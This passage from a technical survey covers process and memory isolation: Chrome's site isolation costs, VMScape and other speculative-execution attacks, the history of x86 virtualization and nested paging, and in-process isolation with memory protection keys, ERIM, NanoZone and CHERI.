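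A site is a registered domain such as example.com, so all its subdomains can share a process. Putting subdomains in separate processes would have risked breaking up to 13.4% of page loads. Even so, site isolation took five years and added or changed about 450,000 lines of code, far more than the library sandboxes in Firefox needed. Most features that deal with a whole page, such as searching or printing, had relied on all its frames being in one process.

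Reis and colleagues compared two groups of Windows users over two weeks in October 2018:

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Page changes that also change process | 5.73% | 56.0% |
| Time until content appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
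| The same after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of processes, because each process did less work and its median memory use fell from 87 MB to 42 MB. Chrome also puts embedded frames from the same site into one process, and does the same with whole tabs from the same site once many processes are open. To hide process startup time, Chrome starts the process while waiting for the network and keeps a spare one ready. This helps less when the user presses the back button, because the old page often loads from the cache without waiting for the network.

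Tests on single pages showed much higher overhead. One site with ten processes needed 89% more memory when nothing else was open. The field measurements are the better guide because people usually have several tabs open that can share processes.

With site isolation on, Chrome removed the compiler defences and restored SharedArrayBuffer and its precise timers, which recovered some speed in exchange for the extra memory. Site isolation also helps against ordinary bugs. In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data. In the six months after, it received two, and site isolation blocked both. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with what site isolation was designed to do.

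### VMScape and other later attacks

Site isolation relies on the hardware to keep processes apart, and researchers keep finding gaps in that separation. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed how a program could read the kernel's recent writes from the buffer that holds them on their way to memory. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) describes attacks on predictions inside microcode, the small programs that carry out a processor's more complex instructions. Intel doesn't publish its microcode, so outsiders can't tell how many similar flaws remain.

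VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, crosses the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. Cloud companies run each customer's operating system in a virtual machine, managed by software called a hypervisor. Part of the hypervisor, often a program named QEMU, runs as an ordinary process on the host. Processor makers had already separated a virtual machine's branch predictions from the host's, but Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports the researchers' finding that the separation was incomplete. A malicious virtual machine can train the predictor so that QEMU speculatively leaks its own memory.

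The attack leaks only 32 bytes a second, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Leaking a 4 KiB page would take about two minutes, but a typical encryption key would take about a second once the attacker has found it. The attack works on all of AMD's Zen processors and on older Intel ones, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. The Linux kernel documentation also lists Intel's Alder Lake and newer generations as affected.

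The defence is to clear the branch predictor after a virtual machine runs and before QEMU resumes. Linux can do this every time the processor leaves a virtual machine, or it can flush less often by waiting until the first return to an ordinary process. Linux Adictos reports a typical slowdown of about 1%, and TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that the researchers considered it negligible. A virtual machine that relies heavily on QEMU's emulated devices probably slows down more, because it triggers more flushes.

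### Why vendors paid, and where they didn't

Without KPTI, any program on a vulnerable machine could have read other users' passwords, and cloud companies could not safely have let customers share a kernel. Vendors couldn't replace the processors already in use, but they could ship a software update that left almost all programs unchanged. The main exceptions were some Windows drivers and antivirus tools that had assumed a shared page table. For most users, protecting kernel memory from other programs was clearly worth a slowdown of a few percent.

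Chrome's choice was less obvious, since it was adding a boundary. Research browsers such as Gazelle and OP had put sites in separate processes years earlier, but no major browser had fully adopted the idea. Google had started work on site isolation before Spectre, to contain ordinary browser bugs. Reis and colleagues write that the team accepted the extra memory use because the attacks were severe and the other defences had serious drawbacks. Spectre probably made Google willing to turn site isolation on by default.

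Windows still runs highly privileged tasks with the old shared page table, and Linux has a startup option that disables KPTI. Linux Journal's *VMScape* describes a similar option for the newer defence. Turning these defences off can be reasonable on a machine that runs only its owner's trusted code.

Phones are the largest exception. In 2019, Chrome for Android began isolating only sites where users enter passwords, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. This added 3–5% to memory use, according to Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). Google (2021) later said that the overhead of isolating every site was still too high for most Android devices. It extended the protection to sites with third-party logins and sites that request it. It also removed the compiler defences from Chrome for Android because they were slow and less effective, which left sites outside the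 isolated group with one fewer protection.

Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* explains that in 2025, users could isolate every site on devices with at least 4 GB of memory by turning on Advanced Protection, a set of stricter security settings. Chromium's *Site Isolation* still lists phones with less than 2 GB as unsupported, along with WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages. On iPhones, Chrome has no site isolation when it uses Apple's WebKit engine, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation support in components/site_isolation/*. Mozilla went further in January 2026 by bringing desktop Firefox's site isolation to Android, according to its *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026). That suggests more phones now have enough memory for site isolation, though probably not yet the cheapest ones.

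## Virtualization extensions on x86

A virtual machine isolates a whole operating system. The hypervisor has to let an unmodified kernel run as if it controlled the machine, while keeping actual control. x86 processors had no hardware support for this until 2005, so VMware implemented it in software. The first hardware extensions were often slower than VMware's software, mainly because of page tables. A second round of extensions fixed this slowdown for most workloads.

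### Popek and Goldberg's condition

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out what a hypervisor must achieve. A guest, the operating system inside a virtual machine, must behave as it would on real hardware, apart from timing and available memory. The processor must run most of the guest's instructions directly, and the hypervisor must keep control of memory and other resources.

In trap-and-emulate, the standard method at the time, the hypervisor runs the guest's kernel in user mode. When the guest kernel tries to change the machine's settings, the processor traps, meaning it stops the guest and jumps to the hypervisor. The hypervisor makes the change to its own record of the virtual machine's state and lets the guest continue.

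This works only if every instruction that matters actually traps. Popek and Goldberg made the condition precise with two definitions:

- A **privileged** instruction runs normally in kernel mode and traps in user mode.
- A **sensitive** instruction changes the processor's mode or the memory a program can reach, or gives a result that depends on the mode or on the program's location in memory.

Popek and Goldberg proved that a hypervisor is possible if all of a machine's sensitive instructions are privileged. Their proof covers a simplified computer without interrupts or input and output devices. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that fails it may still support virtual machines by other means.

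x86 failed it. Adams and Agesen (2006), in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*, give the example of `popf`, an instruction that loads the processor's flags from the stack. One of those flags controls whether devices can interrupt the running code. In kernel mode, `popf` can change this flag. In user mode, the processor leaves the flag as it was and carries on without a trap. If a guest kernel running in user mode used `popf` to turn interrupts off, nothing would happen, and the hypervisor would never find out. The Pentium had 17 instructions that caused problems of this kind.

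### Binary translation

VMware's engineers first virtualized x86 in 1998, according to Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues, in *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor*. Their hypervisor never let the processor run the guest kernel's original code. It ran a translated copy, which it produced as follows:

1. Just before a piece of kernel code runs for the first time, the translator reads up to 12 instructions, stopping early if it reaches a jump.
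2. It copies most of them unchanged. It adjusts jumps, because the copy sits at a different address, and replaces troublesome instructions with safe code. The replacement for `popf` changes a virtual interrupt flag that the hypervisor keeps for the guest.
3. It stores the result in a cache and runs it. It also links the translated pieces to each other, so that later runs go straight from one to the next.

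Applications inside the guest mostly run directly on the processor, without translation. Translating takes about 2,300 cycles per instruction, but frequently run code needs to be translated only once.

Translated code could be faster than the original. An instruction that turns off interrupts took 60 cycles on a Pentium 4, while its replacement only changed a value in memory and took a handful of cycles. Translation also avoided slow traps. In Adams and Agesen's measurements, emulating an instruction that reads the processor's cycle counter took 2,030 cycles with a trap and 216 with translated code. The translator also detected ordinary instructions that trapped often, such as writes to page tables, and replaced them with faster calls to the hypervisor.

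The main alternative was to modify the guest's kernel so that it called the hypervisor directly. Xen took this approach, called paravirtualization. It was fast and allowed a simpler hypervisor, but it couldn't run operating systems whose source code wasn't available to modify.

### The first hardware extensions

Intel and AMD added very similar extensions in 2005 and 2006. Both introduced a guest mode, in which a guest's kernel can run with its usual privileges. The hypervisor fills in a control block with the guest's registers and a list of events that it will handle, and starts the guest. When one of these events occurs, the processor saves the guest's state in the control block and returns to the hypervisor. This is called an exit. The hypervisor handles the event and resumes the guest.

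Many sensitive instructions no longer need the hypervisor. In guest mode, `popf` changes the guest's own copy of the flags, so it doesn't cause an exit. Many other events do, and QEMU's *Micro-Optimizing KVM VM-Exits* (2019) notes that Intel's manual lists 64 basic reasons for an exit. Current virtual machines still run in the same loop of guest entries and exits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes this loop in AMD's confidential virtual machines, where the processor also hides the guest's registers from the hypervisor.

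Adams and Agesen of VMware compared a hypervisor that used Intel's extensions with the company's binary translator on a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. The table shows speed as a share of the same machine's speed without a hypervisor.

| Workload | Binary translation | Hardware extensions |
|---|---|---|
| SPECint (mostly computation) | 96% | 95% |
| Java server | 98% | 99% |
| Apache web server on Windows | 53% | 67% |
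| Apache web server on Linux | 45% | 38% |
| 2D graphics | 63% | 70% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 67% | 55% |
| Program that uses up all the memory | 52% | 20% |
| Creating and ending 40,000 processes | 16% | 6% |

Programs that mostly compute ran at nearly full speed with either software or hardware virtualization. Hardware virtualization was faster for Apache on Windows and for 2D graphics, which make many system calls within a single address space. It was slower when the guest often created processes, switched between them or changed its page tables. Apache was therefore slower with it on Linux, where the default setup uses many processes.

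The comparison favours the translator somewhat, because it was a mature product and the hardware version was new. The translator normally used segment limits to keep the guest out of the hypervisor's memory, but Intel's chips, including the one tested, didn't support these limits in 64-bit mode, so the measured version didn't meet Popek and Goldberg's safety requirement. Adams and Agesen report similar speeds on AMD's Opteron, which did have the limits, so their absence on Intel probably didn't distort the results much.

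They also timed individual operations, in cycles:

| Operation in the guest | No hypervisor | Binary translation | Hardware extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call and return | 242 | 2,308 | 246 |
| Procedure call and return | 11 | 51 | 11 |
| Division by zero | 889 | 3,223 | 1,014 |
| Page fault | 1,093 | 3,927 | 11,242 |
| Reading from a device port | 3,209 | 216 | 15,826 |
| Changing a page-table entry | 1 | 391 | 12,733 |

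Operations that don't cause an exit ran at close to normal speed with the hardware extensions, and those that do were very slow.

### Why page-table updates were the worst case

The MMU can't use a guest's page tables directly, because they don't contain real physical addresses. The guest treats its memory as physical memory starting at address zero, but the hypervisor may have put that memory anywhere in the machine. Early hypervisors therefore kept a second set of tables, called shadow page tables, which mapped the guest's virtual addresses directly to real memory. The processor used these instead of the guest's tables.

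The two sets of page tables have to match, but the guest changes its tables with ordinary memory writes, which don't trap. The hypervisor therefore marks the guest's page tables as read-only. When the guest tries to change an entry, a page fault passes control to the hypervisor, which decodes the instruction, makes the change in both sets and resumes the guest. Each change takes thousands of cycles instead of the usual one.

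Binary translation reduced a page-table change to 391 cycles, because the translator detected which instructions wrote to page tables and replaced them. The hardware version could not do this, so each of these writes caused an exit. Entering the guest took 2,409 cycles and a page-fault exit took 1,931, so one round trip took 4,340 cycles, and a page-table change needed several. On a typical exit, the hypervisor also had to read about ten fields of the control block, at 178 cycles each, to determine what the guest had been doing.

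Windows XP made over a million page-table changes while starting up and shutting down. On the test machine, a million changes would take about 3.4 seconds with the hardware extensions and 0.1 seconds with binary translation.

Intel's next processor design, Core, cut the entry time to 937 cycles, which narrowed the gap with binary translation. Virtualization had added 128 seconds to a kernel compile with binary translation and 219 with the extensions on the Pentium 4, compared with 55 and 77 on Core. Adams and Agesen suspected that the hardware version might still lose on memory operations even if exits took no time, since the hypervisor would still have to work out the guest's state at each exit. They thought it more promising to eliminate the exits, and expected hardware support for a second set of page tables to do that.

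### Nested page tables

With nested paging, the guest manages its own page tables and can change them or switch between processes without an exit to the hypervisor. The hypervisor keeps a separate set, the nested page tables, which map the guest's physical addresses to the machine's physical addresses. When a translation isn't in the TLB, the processor walks both sets.

The drawback is a much longer page-table walk. Bhargava, Serebrin and colleagues (2008), in *Accelerating Two-Dimensional Page Walks for Virtualized Systems*, explain the process on AMD's processors. With four levels in both the guest and the nested tables, it goes like this:

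1. The guest's page-table pointer holds a guest physical address. The processor needs four reads of the nested tables to turn it into a real one.
2. A fifth read fetches the guest's top-level entry.
3. That entry also contains a guest physical address, so the processor repeats the same five reads for each of the guest's three remaining levels. This makes 20 reads in total.
4. The last guest entry gives the guest physical address of the data. Translating it takes four more reads, for a total of 24.

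A nested walk with *n* guest levels and *m* nested levels takes (*n* + 1) × (*m* + 1) − 1 reads. An ordinary four-level walk takes four reads. With five levels on both sides, a nested walk can take 35.

So nested paging makes page-table changes much faster and TLB misses slower. Which effect is larger depends on the program. VMware's *Performance Evaluation of Intel EPT Hardware Assist* (2009) compared nested and shadow tables on the same Intel machine. These are the results for 64-bit guests:

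| Workload | Effect of nested paging |
|---|---|
| Creating processes and waiting for them to end | 7 times as fast |
| Switching between processes | 2.5 times as fast |
| Compiling Apache on 8 virtual processors | 2.3 times as fast |
| Office software for 150 remote users | 30% less processor use |
| SQL Server database on 4 virtual processors | 12% more transactions |
| Oracle database held in memory | No change |
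| Java server on 8 virtual processors, 4 KiB pages | 17% fewer operations |
| The same Java server, large pages | 1% more operations |

Only the Java benchmark lost speed. It rarely changes its page tables but uses a lot of memory, so it often misses the TLB. Large pages of 2 MiB removed the loss. One TLB entry then covers 512 times as much memory, if both the guest and the hypervisor use large pages. The walk also gets shorter, because large pages skip the last level of a table. The maximum falls from 24 reads to 19 if only the nested tables use large pages, and to 15 if the guest's tables do too.

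Processors also speed up the walk by caching parts of it. The upper levels of the tables cover huge areas of memory, so walks reuse the same few entries. Bhargava and colleagues at AMD simulated one small cache for page-table entries and another for finished nested translations. Without either cache, programs ran 23–74% faster outside a virtual machine than inside one. The two caches reduced this gap to at most 28%, and large nested pages then brought the guests to within 7–14% of normal speed. The simulations left out time spent in the hypervisor, so a real system would perform a little worse.

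Larger caches helped only slightly. Most of the remaining delay came from the lowest levels of both sets of tables, which have too many entries to fit in a small cache. Programs that access scattered addresses across very large amounts of memory can therefore still spend a lot of time on nested walks.

### Faster exits and direct access to devices

Exits also became much faster. *Software Techniques for Avoiding Hardware Virtualization Exits* (Agesen, Mattson and colleagues, 2012) lists how long the hardware takes to leave the guest and return. The last column applies the formula for boundary crossings to a 3 GHz processor.

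| Intel processor design | Launch | Cycles per exit and return | Core time lost at 100,000 exits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott | 2005 | 3,963 | 13% |
| Merom | 2006 | 1,579 | 5.3% |
| Penryn | 2008 | 1,266 | 4.2% |
| Nehalem | 2009 | 1,009 | 3.4% |
| Westmere | 2010 | 761 | 2.5% |
| Sandy Bridge | 2011 | 784 | 2.6% |

Nested paging mattered at least as much, because it reduced exits by up to 90% for many workloads. In 2012, Agesen and colleagues reported that hardware virtualization outperformed binary translation on most workloads.

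VMware kept the translator but used it to reduce the number of exits. Exits often come in quick succession, so when one occurs, the hypervisor looks ahead for nearby instructions that would also exit and handles them together. In a Windows graphics test, this cut exits from 46 million to 12 million and raised the score by 50–80%.

Some exits are useful. An idle virtual processor executes a halt instruction, which causes an exit so that the hypervisor can run something else. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that suppressing these exits made short cloud jobs respond faster but wasted processor time on idle loops. Many processors can force an exit when a guest is stuck in a waiting loop. With that feature off, response times rose by 8% for an image-recognition job and by 37% for a data-store benchmark that shared the machine.

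Devices were another large source of exits. A hypervisor usually gives each guest an imitation network card or disk, and the guest may exit each time it uses one. Letting the guest use a real card directly would be faster, but it isn't safe with an ordinary MMU. The card reads and writes memory without going through the processor's page tables, so a malicious guest could program it to overwrite another guest's memory.

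An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes this gap by translating and checking the addresses that devices use. The hypervisor sets up the IOMMU's tables so that the card can reach only the memory of the guest that controls it. The guest can then send and receive data without the hypervisor's help, although the card's interrupts may still cause exits. Intel calls its IOMMU technology VT-d, and Intel's article *Best Practices for Paravirtualization Enhancements from Intel Virtualization Technology EPT and VT-d* lists avoiding device emulation as one of its benefits.

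### How virtual machines became a default

Cloud companies had a strong reason besides security to adopt virtual machines. *Heed the Rise of the Virtual Machines* (Agesen, 2012) shows how quickly servers were gaining processor cores and memory, which let one machine do the work of many. Virtual machines divided up that capacity without changes to customers' software. By 2018, cloud providers most commonly isolated customers by giving each one a separate virtual machine, according to *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (Williams, Koller and Lum, 2018).

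Cloud companies now use virtualization extensions even for small jobs. Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' code on request, often for less than a second. It uses Firecracker, a program that starts small virtual machines quickly, so the hardware isolates these short jobs too.

The extensions also protect parts of a single operating system from each other. Because every memory access in a guest goes through the nested tables, the hypervisor can block accesses that the guest's own kernel has allowed. Windows 11 uses this to protect login secrets and the checks on driver code from its main kernel, and Microsoft turns the feature on by default on many new PCs. On recent phones, Android can similarly use Arm's equivalent extensions to run sensitive code in a virtual machine whose memory the main Android system can't read.

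### Does the isolation come from the hardware?

Williams and colleagues at IBM argued that virtualization hardware contributes less to the isolation of virtual machines than people assume. Processes, including those in containers, can use the host's kernel for complex services such as files and network connections. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it mostly needs the host only to pass on network packets and disk blocks. These simpler requests run less of the host kernel's code, which leaves an attacker fewer bugs to exploit. A process can also have a narrow interface if it includes its own network code in a library and uses the kernel only to send and receive raw packets.

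To test this, Williams and colleagues ran a small web server four ways. They counted how many different Linux kernel functions the server used to answer one request, and measured its speed in a separate test with encrypted connections.

| Setup | Kernel functions used | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 530 | 4,250 |
| Process with its own network code | 353 | 2,988 |
| Virtual machine with hardware support | 443 | 2,820 |
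| Virtual machine emulated entirely in software | 268 | 386 |

The process with its own network code used 20% fewer kernel functions than the hardware-supported virtual machine and was slightly faster. About 120 of the 443 kernel functions the virtual machine used only ran the virtualization hardware. A virtual machine exit also took longer than a system call, at 2,355 cycles compared with 1,094.

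These results show that a narrow interface doesn't require virtualization hardware. They are weaker evidence that processes are safer, because the count covers only what a well-behaved server used for one request. A compromised process can try any system call that a filter doesn't block. Williams and colleagues assumed such a filter would be in place but didn't test one. They also acknowledged that the expected number of vulnerabilities might be a better measure than the amount of code.

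Compatibility is a stronger argument for hardware virtualization. Williams and colleagues recognized that moving kernel services into libraries works only if the libraries support everything a program needs and someone maintains them. A virtual machine gets its narrow interface by running an existing operating system unchanged, and hardware support makes this fast enough to use. The emulated virtual machine had the narrowest interface of the four, but it handled 86% fewer requests than the one with hardware support.

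Still, the hardware doesn't make the interface narrow by itself. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) notes that exits are a possible route of attack because they pass control from the guest to the hypervisor's code, commonly when the guest uses an emulated device. QEMU, the target of VMScape, emulates many devices. Firecracker offers only a few, so it combines the hardware boundary with much of the narrowness that Williams and colleagues wanted.

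## Memory protection keys and isolation inside a process

A web server keeps a secret for each encrypted connection in the same memory as the code that parses requests. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, let outsiders read up to 64 KB of that memory at a time. Moving the secrets into another process would have kept them out of reach, but a busy server uses them 100,000 or more times a second on each core. Aiken and colleagues found that messages between Linux processes took up about a third of the processor at that rate. Intel's memory protection keys put the boundary inside the process. Code can cross it in tens of cycles because crossing doesn't involve the kernel or change the page table.

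### How protection keys work

A protection key is only a label for a group of pages and has nothing to do with encryption. The mechanism has four parts:

1. The kernel gives every page one of 16 keys, using four bits of the page-table entry that were previously unused.
2. Each core has a register called PKRU with two bits per key. They allow the running thread to read and write the pages with that key, only read them, or neither.
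3. On each access, the processor applies both the page's ordinary permissions and the PKRU bits for its key. The access must pass both checks.
4. To change its rights, a program runs an instruction called WRPKRU, which works in user mode.

The protection-key check, like the ordinary permission check, adds no time, and changing a key's access rights doesn't flush the TLB. Because each core has its own PKRU register, one thread can access memory that holds secrets while other threads in the same process cannot.

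Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, timed WRPKRU at about 18 cycles on a recent Intel server processor. Setting up a key still needs the kernel, and took about 270 cycles to allocate the key and about 450 to assign it to a region of memory, but a program does this rarely.

An early test suggested that protection keys would slow a whole system only slightly. In *The Case for Intra-Unikernel Isolation*, Olivier, Barbalace and Ravindran describe adding keys to a unikernel, a small operating system that shares one address space with a single application. The keys separated the application from the kernel, and the kernel's safe code from its unsafe code. Programs ran 0.6% slower on average, and system calls were still three times as fast as on Linux.

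### ERIM's call gates

ERIM, a system from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, uses keys to protect a small trusted component, such as the encryption code, from the rest of the program. This reverses the arrangement for an image decoder, where the library is the part nobody trusts. The trusted component's memory has its own key, which normally stays closed. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, describe the only way in, a short sequence of instructions called a call gate:

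1. The gate runs WRPKRU to open the protected memory.
2. It goes straight to an approved entry point in the trusted component.
3. When the component has finished, the gate runs WRPKRU again to close the memory.
4. It checks that the value it has just loaded really does close the memory, and ends the program if not.

The final check is needed even though the gate chose that value itself, because an attacker who controls the untrusted code could jump directly to the second WRPKRU with a different value in the register.

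WRPKRU took between 11 and 260 cycles on the Intel processors of the time. At 260 cycles each, 100,000 switches a second use 1% of a 2.6 GHz core. A call and its return need two switches, so 100,000 calls a second use up to 2%.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues isolated the session secrets in NGINX, a widely used web server, and compared ERIM with three alternatives:

| Mechanism | Largest loss of throughput |
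|---|---|
| ERIM | 4.8% |
| Hypervisor page tables that the program can switch itself | 14.4% |
| Compiler-inserted checks, using Intel's bounds-checking instructions | about 30% |
| Several page tables in one process, switched by the kernel | 65% |

ERIM's gate is fast partly because it doesn't clear registers, pass arguments or switch to a private stack. Trusted code that handles secrets has to do some of this itself, and in a multithreaded program it needs a private stack for each thread. Isolating two components that distrust each other requires all three steps.

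### Untrusted code can run WRPKRU too

Any code in the process can run WRPKRU, so the keys alone stop accidents and simple memory errors but not an attacker who has taken over the program. ERIM inspects all code before it can run and accepts a WRPKRU only if it is immediately followed by an approved entry point or the gate's closing check. It also guards XRSTOR, which can change PKRU when it restores saved registers.

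The inspection has to look at every byte, because x86 instructions can start at any byte and an attacker can jump into the middle of one. The three bytes of WRPKRU (0F 01 EF in hexadecimal) can occur by chance inside a longer instruction or across two neighbouring ones. ERIM removes these accidental copies by rewriting the program. If the bytes span two instructions, it puts a one-byte instruction that does nothing between them. If they are part of a number, it can split the number. For example, adding 0F01EF00 becomes adding 0E01EF00 and then 01000000.

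A program could also load new code later, so ERIM intercepts the system calls that make memory executable. It scans each page at most once, which keeps the overhead low unless the program generates code constantly. A just-in-time compiler has to avoid emitting the forbidden bytes, or the program may crash.

Inspecting the program doesn't cover what the kernel will do on its behalf. The processor applies keys only to code in user mode, so the kernel has to check them in software. In *PKU Pitfalls*, Connor and colleagues (2020) used gaps in those checks to defeat ERIM and a similar system called Hodor. For example, Linux gives every process a file that shows the process's own memory, and reads through that file ignored the keys. Attackers could also choose their own PKRU value by tampering with the saved registers that the kernel restores after it interrupts a program. Blocking such routes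 means filtering more system calls, which slows those calls and adds the filter to the trusted computing base.

In another attack, which *NANOZONE* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls a borrowed gate, the attacker leaves the gate intact but corrupts a return address or function pointer so that the program reaches a legitimate call to the gate at the wrong moment. The gate's own checks don't detect this. ERIM's boundary still keeps the attacker from reading the secret directly, but the trusted component may carry out a request it should have refused. *NANOZONE* prevents most of these attacks by keeping protected copies of return addresses and function pointers and checking them before each jump. That slowed a set of standard C benchmarks by 7.1% on average and NGINX by 1.6%, so protecting the gate can take more time than running it.

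Neither ERIM nor NanoZone tries to stop side channels. That matters because of attacks like Spectre, which drove browser makers to separate processes.

Keys are more dependable against an attacker who can corrupt memory but can't yet run their own code. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, uses them against such attackers. It compiles JavaScript to machine code while a page runs, so it must sometimes write to memory that the processor will later execute. The 2023 post *Control-flow integrity in V8* explains that a key can make this memory writable only for the thread doing the compiling. With ordinary page permissions, every thread would gain write access, and an attacker could use another thread to plant instructions. V8's keys add a layer of protection inside the web-page process, but Chrome still relies on site isolation to keep websites apart.

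### Checking addresses in software

Software fault isolation creates a similar boundary without special hardware. Wahbe, Lucco, Anderson and Graham introduced it in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). The untrusted library gets a region of memory in which all addresses start with the same bits. Before each write or computed jump, added instructions force the address to start with those bits, so a wild pointer can't make the library write or jump outside its region. The address stays in a register reserved for this purpose, which still holds a safe address if an attacker jumps past the added instructions.

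On 1993 workstations, software fault isolation slowed programs by roughly 4% when it covered writes and jumps, and by around 20% when it also covered reads. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite overheads of up to 42% for Native Client, Google's later software sandbox for x86 code. WebAssembly avoids many explicit checks by using 32-bit addresses within a large reserved region, but Kolosick and colleagues' font test still took nearly twice as long with it. Lightweight Fault Isolation, which Yedidia published in 2024, returns to the 1993 approach on 64-bit Arm processors. Its overhead is around 7% on standard benchmarks, and tens of thousands of sandboxes fit in one process.

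The overhead of software checks grows with how long the library runs, while the overhead of protection keys grows with how often the program calls it. Suppose a library uses half of a 3 GHz core. Software checks with a 7% overhead take 105 million cycles a second. If a call and return through a key-based boundary takes 400 cycles, including saving registers and switching stacks, keys are faster below about 260,000 calls a second. For a library that uses a tenth of the core, the threshold is about 52,000. This assumes crossings into the software sandbox take almost no time, which Kolosick and colleagues achieved for WebAssembly.

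Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues argue that software checks also need protection against hijacked jumps, and cite an overhead of at least 15% for one such defence on the Apache web server. This objection is weaker against WebAssembly and Lightweight Fault Isolation because both restrict jumps by design, and their stated overheads already include those restrictions.

### When there are more domains than keys

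Sixteen keys are enough to separate a few components, but a server with a separate domain for every client needs hundreds. Programs that run out of keys also have to reuse them, which is risky. Meignan--Masson and colleagues point out that freeing a key doesn't remove it from its old pages, so code that later receives the same key can access those pages.

Several systems increase the number of domains. The libmpk library reassigns keys from domains that aren't in use, but it must then change the page-table entry of every page in those domains. EPK combines keys with a hypervisor's page tables and reaches 7,680 domains. Donky stores a ten-bit key for each page, which allows 1,024 domains, but it needs a modified processor.

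Arm's equivalent of protection keys, the Permission Overlay Extension, provides even fewer domains. With the page tables in common use, it has three bits per page and reserves one of the eight values, which leaves seven. NanoZone combines these seven with four spare settings in another Arm permission feature to get 28 domains. It then reuses those 28 in separate ranges of physical memory, with no fixed limit on the number of ranges.

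Switching among seven domains happens in user mode and took 74 cycles in a basic test. Leaving the group requires a call to trusted firmware, which took about 6,170 cycles. Liu and colleagues measured the average as the number of domains grew:

| Domains per core | Average cycles per switch | Switches that need the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86 | 0% |
| 14 | 198 | 1.8% |
| 28 | 256 | 2.7% |
| 112 | 301 | 3.4% |
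| 224 | 303 | 3.5% |

The average levels off because NanoZone keeps each connection in the same domain and gives each thread a block of 28 neighbouring domains, so most switches stay within a group of seven. A program whose switches left their group more often would have a much higher average, about 3,100 cycles if half its switches needed the firmware.

These are estimates, because no processor on sale had all the necessary Arm features. Liu and colleagues used an older board and substituted registers that should take about as long to access.

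NGINX lost 21.8% of its throughput under NanoZone. Most of that loss came from protecting the process against a malicious operating system, a much more ambitious goal than ERIM's. Adding boundaries inside the process reduced throughput by only about 5% compared with Shelter, an earlier system that protects whole processes from the operating system. A version of NanoZone that called the firmware on every switch was 1% slower than the full design, so fast switching evidently mattered little for this server on this board. A workload that crosses the boundaries more often would be a better test of it.

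### Rights that depend on where the code is

With Intel's keys, a thread's rights depend only on a register that the thread can change, so untrusted code can change its own rights. Arm's second version of permission overlays, POE2, addresses this by making rights also depend on the key of the page containing the running code and on a state number attached to the thread. The kernel fills in tables that list what each combination may access and which state numbers it may change to. *Complets* (Sartakov, 2026) explains the design and proposes a way to program it.

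Suppose component A runs from pages with key 1 in state 0, and component B from pages with key 2 in state 1. A thread in A can't reach B in one step, because no instruction changes both the code location and the state. It crosses like this:

1. The thread runs an instruction called TCHANGE to move to state 1. The processor allows this only if the kernel's tables permit it.
2. The thread is now in an intermediate condition, still running A's code but in state 1. The tables can give this combination very few rights.
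3. The thread jumps to B's code. Its location and state now match B's entry in the tables, and it receives B's rights.

The kernel isn't involved in any of these steps. A gains nothing by running TCHANGE on its own, so scanning programs for dangerous bytes should no longer be necessary.

In step 3, the thread can still jump to any executable address in B, including the middle of a function, which could let it skip a security check. Sartakov prevents this by routing every crossing through a trampoline, a small piece of trusted code that identifies the calling component, saves its registers and jumps to the approved entry point. The trampoline is under 100 instructions long and stores no data of its own, so an attacker has little to misuse.

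A one-way crossing takes about 75 instructions, far more than ERIM's gate. Sartakov ran the system on Arm's software model of the processor, which reproduces what instructions do but not how long they take, so nobody yet knows the overhead in cycles. The tables have to be cached, and the overhead will depend largely on how well processor designers do that. POE2 also doesn't solve the shortage of keys, because Sartakov's strictest design gives each component its own key and state number.

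### Keys, tagging and CHERI in databases

Databases are hard to protect with any of these mechanisms because they're large, performance-sensitive and mostly written in C or C++. Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested memory tagging (which checks that a number in the pointer matches one assigned to the memory) and CHERI (which gives each pointer bounds and permissions) at several levels, from single instructions through six common data structures to six complete databases. They also timed the instructions for Intel's protection keys but didn't try the keys in a database, because a page is too large a unit to protect individual objects.

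The tagging tests ran on a commercial 192-core Arm server and the CHERI tests on Morello, a four-core research prototype. Each percentage compares a protected database with the unprotected version on the same machine.

| Database | Slowdown with tagging | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 1% | 5% |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 7% | 53% |
| LevelDB, data on disk | 1% | 48% |
| SQLite | None measurable | None measurable |
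| LadyBugDB | 9–14% | Negligible |
| MySQL | At most 6% | Not ported |
| DuckDB | Within 5% on average | Only simple queries worked |

Individual data structures slowed down more than whole databases, which also spend time parsing queries, logging and doing other work that uses fewer pointers. Inserting into one kind of search tree took 38% longer with tagging and 200% longer with CHERI.

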